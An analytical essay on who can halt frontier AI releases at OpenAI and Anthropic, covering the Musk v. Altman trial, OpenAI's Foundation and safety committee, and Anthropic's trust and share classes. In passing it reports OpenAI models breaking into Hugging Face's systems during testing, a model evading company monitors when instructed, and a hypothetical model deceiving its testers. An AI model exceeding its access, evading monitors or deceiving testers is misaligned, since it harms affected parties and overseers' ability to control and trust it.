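Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and now controls a competitor. In *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, he accused Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted them to hand over up to $150 billion to the nonprofit and wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Altman's 2023 dismissal came up as evidence about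 whether he was honest and who really controlled the nonprofit.

Nadella acknowledged at trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors who might join if Altman returned, and had vetoed at least two of them, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. One of the 14 later joined the board. Altman had asked for Microsoft's views in text messages on the Tuesday, while he was negotiating his return. Nadella described those views as suggestions and testified that the board could have ignored them, according to GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*.

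OpenAI's directors had the legal right to choose who would oversee Altman next, but by Tuesday they had very little bargaining power left. Altman, whom they had just dismissed as chief executive, was asking Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, who those overseers should be. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said that Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI, according to ABC7 News.

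David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as a paid expert for Musk. He said that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that OpenAI's board should not have accepted incomplete or unreliable information from Altman. His answers about OpenAI assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts.

The jury rejected Musk's suit on 18 May 2026 because it found that he had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. Even if Musk had sued in time, the jury would not have decided whether Altman had lied to his directors in 2023 or whether they had been right to dismiss him, because neither of Musk's claims depended on those questions. The verdict therefore does not prove that the old board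 was wrong.

### Where the board's power stopped working

In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, Altman said that the board had "the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* also reported that he clarified to the court that the outgoing board had formally rehired him and appointed the new directors. The old board therefore kept its formal authority until the end, when it used that authority to reverse its own decision.

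Four directors voted to remove Altman as chief executive and board member, as the bylaws allowed, and Murati took over. But the directors failed to install a successor whom the staff would work for. Murati had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, yet within two days she was planning to rehire him. Shear, who replaced her, had barely started when almost all the staff threatened to leave. The board could still appoint whomever it liked, but if the staff had carried out their threat, only about 25 employees would have remained.

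Altman and Brockman had lost their seats, which left four directors. After Sutskever changed his mind, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still have outvoted him three to one, but they gave in.

The directors could also have let the company collapse, as Toner's remark implied. Directors of an ordinary corporation would have found that very hard to defend, but OpenAI's directors owed their loyalty to the charitable mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Closing the company could conceivably serve that mission in some circumstances. Sutskever told the lawyers that he could imagine such circumstances, but that they definitely did not exist in November 2023.

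Microsoft's offer made this option much worse. The same researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit board would have had no authority over them. Campbell signed the employees' letter because, according to a trial report on SarkariForms, she feared that without Altman everyone would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Shear also defended Altman's return as the path that "maximized safety" while doing right by everyone involved.

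### Why the staff sided with Altman

OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave because they had somewhere to go. Resigning in protest normally costs people their income, but after Sunday night the employees could expect to keep their colleagues, their chief executive and a salary. Nadella testified that he was "very worried that the employees were all going to leave en masse", according to The American Bazaar. Nobody had to act on the threat, so it is unclear how many of the 745 people who made it would have left. Some may have signed because everyone around them was signing, or because they wanted the share sale to go ahead.

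The directors made it easy for Altman to win people over. They gave their staff one sentence about candour, with nothing to back it up, while Altman and Brockman were talking to employees directly. Nadella said he never got a clear explanation from them either, and called the affair "amateur city". Sutskever had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way", which suggests that the directors had no plan for a revolt. He blamed haste, inexperience and bad legal advice. The directors may have had a better reason for their silence, since almost any example they gave would have pointed to Murati as the source.

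A fuller explanation might not have saved the directors. In May 2026, newspapers around the world reported the former directors' testimony and the accusations in Sutskever's memo, and Altman kept his job without any comparable revolt. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI's valuation had risen about tenfold since 2023, to $852 billion, so the staff had even more to lose from a crisis, and some of the people most worried about safety had already left. Still, it counts against the idea that employees would have deserted Altman if they had known what the directors knew.

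Perhaps the directors did not have a good enough case. Much of the memo rested on what Murati had told Sutskever. He did not check her claims with the people they concerned because, he said, it did not occur to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". But the directors also had their own dealings with Altman to go on, and McCauley said other senior leaders had raised concerns. A weak memo can't explain why employees signed the letter on Monday, since they had not seen the memo. It may explain why the directors published so little. They had not done the investigation that would have given them examples they could defend in public.

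The staff's freedom to leave was probably the decisive factor, because a board with a poor explanation and little documented evidence can still keep a chief executive out if the staff have to stay. It would have helped if the directors had first finished an inquiry, warned Microsoft and found a successor who would not change sides. Fewer staff might then have signed, though nobody can say how many fewer, and losing even 300 of 770 people would have done enormous damage.

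Staff loyalty does not always get a dismissed executive reinstated. It brought Arthur Demoulas back to the supermarket chain Market Basket in 2014, but he had not been reinstated after his second dismissal when a court ruled in the case over it in April 2026. However, Market Basket's employees had no offer like the one Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff, from a company that could employ most of them under the same boss.

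## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its power to halt a release

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 could not make the dismissal last, because almost all the staff threatened to leave with him. OpenAI's nonprofit can also hold back a single model through its Safety and Security Committee. Staff have to accept much less in that case, because everyone, including Altman, keeps their job. The October 2025 restructuring preserved this power and made it part of OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general.

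### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI wanted to restructure because its nonprofit form made it hard to raise money and pay employees in shares, as the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett explained in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in 2025 the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

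Delaware and California had this influence because a charity has no owners to object when its directors give away something valuable. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state.

The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft, which had backed Altman in 2023, gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, according to Fortune (2025). The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. In March 2026 OpenAI raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If it issued new shares for all of that money, the earlier shareholders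 kept about 86% of the company. Not For Private Gain calculates that the Foundation's share would then have fallen to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, called Class N, and does not depend on these percentages. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the commercial company's directors for as long as it holds these shares. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up the shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself.

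The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public, not to the company's investors. The commercial company's directors must normally balance investors' interests against the mission, as in any public benefit corporation. Most of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards, so even on an ordinary business question, such as the price of a subscription, they may have to consider investors' interests when acting for the company and disregard them when acting for the Foundation.

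### What the agreements require on safety

Both boards must apply the same standard on safety. The commercial company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission "in respect of safety and security issues", which rules out weighing shareholders' financial interests. The same rule covers the committee's decisions.

The rule limits the directors' reasons more than their choices. If the model in the March example were OpenAI's, the directors could not consider the $2 billion that shareholders would lose from a 90-day delay. But a director could argue that OpenAI needs the $2 billion to make its next model safer, or that customers would switch to a less careful rival. Both arguments are about the mission, so directors who want to launch on time will rarely lack a permitted reason.

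It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security issues". A release date looks like a commercial matter until someone raises a safety concern, and the first people to hear such concerns work for management.

The committee's main power is to require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This is useful because the thresholds cover only dangers that the company listed in advance, such as help with cyberattacks. A model that deceives its testers might not cross any threshold, but the committee could still halt its release.

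The clause on halting mentions only releases, but a model can do damage before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing in July 2026, and a power to stop releases would not have prevented that. The memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. This could well cover training and testing, since the memorandum refers to both the development and the deployment of models. The details are in a contract between the Foundation and the company, which OpenAI had to give to California's attorney general but has not published.

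### From test results to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, sets out the first steps. In the March example, the safety team would give its results to the Safety Advisory Group, which might recommend three more months of testing. Altman, or someone he designated, would then accept or reject the recommendation.

The committee would have a release to halt only if Altman rejected the delay. It could then approve the release, ask for more data, set conditions or stop the model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, referred in his court testimony to the committee's "final review" of models, so it apparently examines them before release.

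It is less clear what happens if the committee does nothing. The framework gives it "oversight" of management's decisions, which suggests that a release goes ahead unless the committee steps in. The memorandum gives it an approval right, which suggests that the company must wait for the committee's approval. Part-time directors would find the approval right much easier to use, because they could hold up a release until they had finished reviewing it. With only oversight, they would have to notice the problem, agree on it and act before 1 March. The memorandum is the later document, since OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, but only the unpublished contract could settle the question.

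If management launched the model anyway, the Foundation could sue to enforce its contract. It could also replace the commercial company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss Altman. The model would probably be released before either step was complete, but OpenAI could still withdraw it if it ran on the company's own servers.

### Who sits on the two boards

The Foundation had eleven directors after its September 2026 appointment. Nine of them also sit on the commercial company's board: Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano.

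Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI, Altman was also a member of the committee when Kolter joined it in 2024, so the chief executive sat on the body that reviewed his own decisions. Altman had left it by mid-September that year, The Verge reported. The agreements now bar the committee's chair from the commercial board. Kolter may attend all of its meetings as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive. But this right does not help him discover anything that management keeps from the directors.

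The OpenAI Foundation, which appointed Christiano, announced that he would be a director of the Foundation, a member of its Safety and Security Committee and a non-voting observer on the commercial board. He can therefore vote on whether the Foundation halts a model, but not on how the company makes money from its models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* instead described him as joining both boards.

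Christiano's appointment also came shortly before a deadline. The agreements gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who did not sit on the commercial board. He clearly satisfies the Delaware version. The California memorandum requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. If "current" means someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025, a new recruit does not count, and one of the existing directors needed to leave the commercial board. The more natural reading is probably that anyone on the Foundation's board at the deadline counts.

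Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is also an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable.

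Some readers of the statement doubted that Christiano would speak out. One commenter, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that such ties had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave with low integrity. Others asked about the agreement he signed when he left the company in 2021. Christiano confirmed that it was OpenAI's standard agreement, which a commenter said restricted criticism of the company, and said that he holds no OpenAI shares. His public doubts about the whole industry, including OpenAI, are only slight evidence that he would speak out, because it is easier to criticise an industry in general than to vote against a particular launch that colleagues want. He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's own safety practices.

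Kolter and Christiano can't outvote the other members of the committee if it has more than three members. Any others come from the Foundation's board, so they also sit on the commercial board. The nonprofit's board gave the committee its authority in a written decision in September 2024. It could presumably narrow that authority if it told the attorneys general first, and directors who also sit on the commercial board hold nine of its eleven votes.

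Several of the nine directors also do business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company Quora is a major customer through its Poe service. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The commercial board decides which of its own members are independent. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, which the commercial company's compliance chief helps teach.

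The committee's apparent lack of staff may also be the Foundation's choice. The memorandum obliges the company to lend the Foundation, free of charge, whatever employees, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. Kolter's committee could therefore have engineers to repeat the deception tests if the board insisted. Not For Private Gain quotes Taylor's testimony that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description from the chair of a board whose committee can overrule the company on safety, though he was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to describe the committee.

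### What the committee has done so far

The committee has used its influence, but no public record shows it halting a release against management's wishes. The best evidence is Kolter's May 2026 testimony about two formal requests for a delay, which Field and Lopatto also reported from the courtroom. *Not For Private Gain* treats this as proof that the committee can use its authority. Kolter was under oath and had no obvious reason to invent the delays.

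But his testimony does not show what would happen if management refused, because the company went along with both requests. Kolter's answer also covered the whole period up to the trial, and the committee already had the power to halt releases before the October 2025 restructuring. One or both delays may therefore have come before the restructuring, when the nonprofit's position was different.

Some of OpenAI's most important safety announcements do not mention the committee. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the highest risk level for cybersecurity. *Safety overview* (2026), published for the launch, lists many safeguards but also reports that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to try. A committee with the power to stop a model that meets every threshold would surely want to discuss that finding, but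 the overview does not mention any such discussion.

Management has also stopped work itself. It paused some model work in August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported, and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra a month later. Jackson credited the company with dropping Astra. The committee might have privately asked for the cancellation, management might have expected the committee to object, or the committee might have had no part in the decision. Outsiders can't tell which, although OpenAI could publish the dates of the committee's decisions without revealing anything about how its models work.

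The committee had a more visible role after the Hugging Face incident, but it was overseeing an investigation after the damage was done. OpenAI said its review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report in August.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the restructuring closed. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. That claim was too strong even then, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman two years earlier, and Kolter's testimony about delays has since weakened it further. But Altman returned, and the company accepted the delays, so Weissman may still be right that the nonprofit's control would not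 hold in a serious dispute.

Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar who worries that directors who sit on both boards will be dazzled by profits, still thinks the agreements offer more protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals. She told Stokel-Walker that those would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little meaningful control over the business. She is clearly right that the agreements are better, since a charity that only gave out grants could not have delayed any model. Bartlett also expected a "pretty active role" for the committee. Aprill's other doubt, that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to make so little public, is harder to answer. The agreements give the committee enough power to stop a dangerous model, but most of the members who decide whether to use that power may also be responsible for the company's commercial success.

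### Who can enforce the agreements

California's attorney general can take the nonprofit to the Superior Court in San Francisco if it breaks the memorandum. The memorandum sets no fines and does not list what the court may order. The most useful remedy would probably be an injunction ordering OpenAI, for example, to restore the committee's approval right. OpenAI cannot cancel the memorandum alone, because both sides must consent in writing. Delaware's attorney general can also represent the charity's beneficiaries.

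The attorneys general would find it much harder to make the committee use its powers than to stop OpenAI from weakening it. OpenAI would break the memorandum if it abolished the approval right or put Kolter on the commercial board, but the committee could read an alarming report and approve the release anyway without breaching that part of the agreement. To challenge the approval, a state would have to show that the directors had considered shareholders' financial interests or neglected their duties to the charity, which would be difficult if they could explain their vote in terms of the mission.

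A state also has to learn that something is wrong. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the plan at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not give the state a veto, so the notice period is time to prepare a lawsuit. For routine oversight, the company's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The Safety and Security Committee has no such obligation, although its members should know the most about any disagreement over a release.

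At least once a year, the company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include the committee's interventions, but the memorandum does not require that much detail.

Private individuals have very little chance of enforcing the arrangement. The memorandum covers only the nonprofit and the state, so members of the public cannot sue under it. Elon Musk's suit instead sought to undo the 2025 conversion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He lost and said he would appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The Foundation has a large enough stake to sue the commercial company's directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board and would be deciding whether to sue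 themselves.

### What a share listing could change

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report that Not For Private Gain cites. Going public should not by itself let new investors choose the directors. The company generally needs the Foundation's approval to create shares that carry votes for directors, and California must get 21 days' notice before the Foundation gives up its sole right to appoint them. The memorandum makes an exception for some issues of Class B shares but does not explain what votes those shares carry.

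The Foundation could still agree to weaker rights if banks or large investors asked for them as part of the listing. Its directors would have to justify the change as good for the mission, perhaps by arguing that the money would help OpenAI build safer systems. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm in advance that both the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

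A stock market listing could also reveal more about the committee's powers. OpenAI would have to publish a prospectus, and investors would want to know who can stop the company from selling its newest model. OpenAI would probably have to describe the approval right in some detail, and might have to publish the contract itself. Outsiders could then check whether every release needs the committee's approval, and whether the right also covers training.

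## Anthropic's trust, founders and public shareholders

Anthropic has already made the kind of disclosure OpenAI would have to make if it went public. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the Long-Term Benefit Trust opaque because Anthropic had not published its terms. Four days later the company filed its prospectus, attaching a proposed new charter and the trust agreement. Trading began on 19 November and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

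Anthropic last
revised its prospectus two days before trading began, in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Most published analysis of the company's structure covers the October version, so some details may have changed since.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of shares, as Lichtenberg explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The public can buy only Class A.

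| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
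| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Investors used to control one of the three board seats that the trust does not fill. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, and common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The founders can now use their votes to block any candidate for these three seats.

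The founders have more than 50.1% of the vote because each of them also owns about 240 million Class A shares, or almost 1.7 billion together. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for its public benefit work, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own roughly a tenth of the company and have at least 55% of the general vote. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

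### What would end the founders' control

Seven people own the company that holds the founders' share: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not among them (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

The founders' control ends once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so four could leave without affecting the founders' share of the vote. If the remaining three decided by majority, two people would control most of the general vote. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity, but Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the founders' share.

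When the founders' share disappears, Class A holders will presumably elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but they will not be able to replace them quickly. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, which compares the system to US Senate elections. If each group contained one of the three seats, an investor would need three annual elections to win them all, and would then have only three of the seven votes.

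The trust's own share does not expire, so the trust would become the strongest body in the company. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that somebody who does not care about the mission ends up with the trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, although these leave them a great deal of discretion.

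### When the trust's directors want a delay

Suppose the model in the March example is Anthropic's. The four directors chosen by the trust want three more months of testing, and Dario Amodei refuses. If all seven seats are full, the four can order the delay and dismiss him as chief executive if he still refuses. They cannot remove him from the board, because the founders' share decides his seat. Unlike Sam Altman in 2023, he would remain a director and could vote on his successor.

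If one of the four directors sides with management, the delay fails by four to three. The trust can replace that director, but the trustees would first have to agree to do so and find a candidate, and the release date might pass before they did.

An empty seat is a bigger problem. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trust had not replaced him by early October. The board would then have had three trust directors and three others. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. Amodei could therefore have settled the argument about the release date himself, though probably not a vote on his own dismissal. If the new charter keeps this rule, the trust loses its majority whenever it leaves a seat empty.

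The trust may also not be able to fill its fourth seat freely. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the proposed charter sets additional approval requirements for one of the trust's seats, but Sharma does not specify whose approval is needed. If the founders or management had to agree, the trust could choose only three directors by itself, which is less than a majority.

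The trustees cannot order the delay themselves. Bilanz describes the trust as able to block major decisions, but loops found weaker powers in the earlier charter. Under that charter, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust could then try to stop them through its directors. Anthropic's safety policy also requires the trust's approval for some risk reports. To delay an ordinary release, the trust has to rely on the four directors.

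### When the founders are cautious and investors object

Suppose the founders want the three months, and public shareholders want the model released in March. An investor could nominate rival candidates for the three seats the trust does not fill, but those candidates would lose if the founders voted together. Anthropic told buyers in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. They also had no vote on delaying Anthropic's next training run, a decision Amodei announced eleven days after the listing.

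Investors could still sue the directors for balancing profit and public benefit badly, but they would almost certainly lose. They would also struggle to argue that Anthropic had misled them. According to Sharma, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety assessments might lead it to delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use.

Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote their share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, which gives public shareholders control of the election. Suppose three founders want to keep a cautious director, three want to replace her and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes go to the challenger, so do 60% of the founders' votes, and the challenger wins.

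Investors who cannot win a vote can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would cost employees money. Business partners can press the company through contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, Rijo reported, so a delay that reduced revenue might also make it harder to fund the next model. Google can have this influence even though its Class N shares carry no votes.

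The founders have much less protection against the trust. If the four directors chosen by the trust thought the extra testing was unnecessary, they could outvote the Amodeis and release the model. The voting rules don't ensure that the trust is more cautious than the founders, some of whom have worked on AI safety for years. If the trust chose directors who mainly worried about losing customers to a rival, the founders could not use their 50.1% to replace them.

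### Who can change the trust

Commentators disagree about who can change the trust, partly because the rules have changed. In its original explanation of the trust, Anthropic described two ways to change it. The trustees could agree on most changes with the board or with the other shareholders. If the trustees refused, sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without them. Anthropic called this second route a failsafe and justified it on the grounds that the design was experimental.

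*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier charter, quotes the thresholds for overriding the trust. One option required the agreement of founders and of several groups of preferred shareholders, including 75% of the votes in the largest category. The other required 85% of all ordinary voting power, excluding the trust's own shares. These rules gave early investors a real part in any such attempt.

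By October 2026 the charter contained no such override. loops found that shareholders could turn the trust's share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes, and inferred that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not yet published that agreement.

Mowshowitz's conclusion that founders and employees can together overrule the trust is consistent with the account by loops, who described the charter before the listing and expected Anthropic to amend it again. It also helps explain the Class E shares, which Anthropic issued to employees but not founders, with votes only on "certain limited matters". If the founders could override the trust alone, they would have no obvious need for the employees' agreement.

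On the best available evidence, founders and employees acting together can therefore override the trust. Neither the founders nor the public shareholders appear able to do so alone. For the rule after the listing, this conclusion relies on Mowshowitz's reading. The trust's protection also depends heavily on how many employees must agree. If a simple majority is enough, a popular chief executive could probably get it. A requirement of 85% would protect the trust from almost anything short of a near-unanimous revolt like the one by OpenAI's staff in 2023.

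Suppose the founders want to cut the trust's seats from four to three after an argument over a delay. They could first ask the trustees to agree. If the trustees refused, the founders could not pass the change with their 50.1% alone, because Delaware law normally requires a board to approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the trust's directors are a majority of the board. A class of shares also normally gets a separate vote on an amendment that would damage its special rights, and the trust owns the only Class T share. The founders would need to use the override in the trust agreement, with the employees' support.

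In 2023, OpenAI's staff could only threaten to leave, while Anthropic's employees would have a lawful vote on the trust's future. A vote could make a crisis calmer, since nobody would have to resign to be heard, but it would also give Amodei a way to campaign against directors who had overruled him. Those directors would have to persuade the staff that the delay was right. The staff might well be more open to that argument than most, since many joined for Anthropic's safety mission, but they also own shares that a delay could make less valuable.

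### Who can enforce the trust agreement

The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected that aim. The agreement therefore has to specify who can enforce it in court. According to Sharma, the voting trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can all do so.

Outside shareholders can sue under the agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the voting power of what it calls "Non-Trust Voting Shares". They can act as a group, but they must have held that much continuously for at least a year and keep holding it until the lawsuit ends. The calculation leaves out the founders' share and any shares that trustees own.

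Ten per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $150 billion, but the threshold for a lawsuit is somewhat lower because Class N shares have no votes. If a quarter of Anthropic's shares were Class N, a group would need about $112 billion of the remaining $1.125 trillion. The public offering raised $81.3 billion, so its buyers would probably have fallen short even if they had all joined the same lawsuit. They would also have to wait until at least November 2027, a year after they bought their shares.

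Any Class N shares Amazon holds would not count towards the threshold for enforcing the trust agreement, so it could fall short even if its stake reached the 12% cap in its agreement with Anthropic. The trust agreement is much harder to enforce than a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, which shareholders in a listed company can enforce if they hold $2 million of its shares.

The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold, but they are also the most likely parties to a dispute. If the founders tried to override the trust without following the rules, the trustees could sue. If the trustees neglected their duties, the company or the founders could sue them. But if both the trustees and the founders became careless about safety, only shareholders who together held roughly $100 billion in stock could enforce the agreement. Anthropic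 was never a nonprofit, so it has no agreements with attorneys general like those that bind OpenAI.

### The trustees

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. As of late October 2026, four of the five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was previously a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

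The trustees are eminent and do not obviously need anything from Anthropic. When it appointed Bernanke, Anthropic described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". When it announced an earlier trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, it described the trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and management. The second description is closer to the trust's powers, because a trustee who dislikes a release can advise against it but usually needs a director to vote against it.

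None of the four has a background mainly in AI safety. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields trustees are supposed to have expertise in, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, was one of the trust's first members but left in 2024.

It is unclear how much the trustees' lack of technical expertise matters. Their job is mostly to judge people, and a former central banker like Bernanke may be quite good at recognising a director who will resist pressure. He has also had to make unpopular decisions with incomplete information. But the trustees would find it hard to tell whether their directors were asking the right questions about a model that deceives its testers. They might also choose directors who resemble themselves, leaving no one on the trust or the board who could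 read the test results without help.

The trust's choice of directors suggests that this has happened. With one seat empty, its directors in October were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The directors who know most about AI are the Amodeis, who are Anthropic's chief executive and president. If the board argued over whether the deception tests justify a delay, the trust's directors would be weighing their judgment against that of two people who would know far more about the model.

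### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of models. Its two members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Before each release, a group of employees called the Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. Sharma explains that the company then decides case by case whether to develop or release it.

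In the March example, the committee would be the natural place for the safety team to bring the deception tests. Narasimhan's experience is useful here because drug companies routinely spend years testing products before they can sell them, but he also has a large company to run.

Public accounts of the committee describe oversight but do not mention a power to stop a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has in writing. Narasimhan and Liddell would probably have to take the matter to the full board, where they would need two more votes. Those could come from Hastings and a fourth trust director, if that seat was filled.

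The Amodeis are not on the safety and risk committee, but Daniela Amodei is on the nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors do that committee's work. KSL reported that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The exemption exists because a controlling shareholder can look after its own interests. At Anthropic, it lets an executive help oversee corporate governance, even though the trust is supposed to be independent of executives.

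### Protection from investors, and its price

Anthropic designed this structure to stop investors from forcing it to put profit first. Its prospectus calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". An ordinary listed company that held back a model for three months might soon face an investor campaign to replace its directors. Anthropic's directors can ignore such a campaign, and investors knew this when they bought its shares.

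Founders now often keep control after a listing. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have lagged by 2.4 points. These returns are not evidence about safety, and they are only weak evidence that founder control helps a company, because the most promising companies can most easily persuade investors to accept it.

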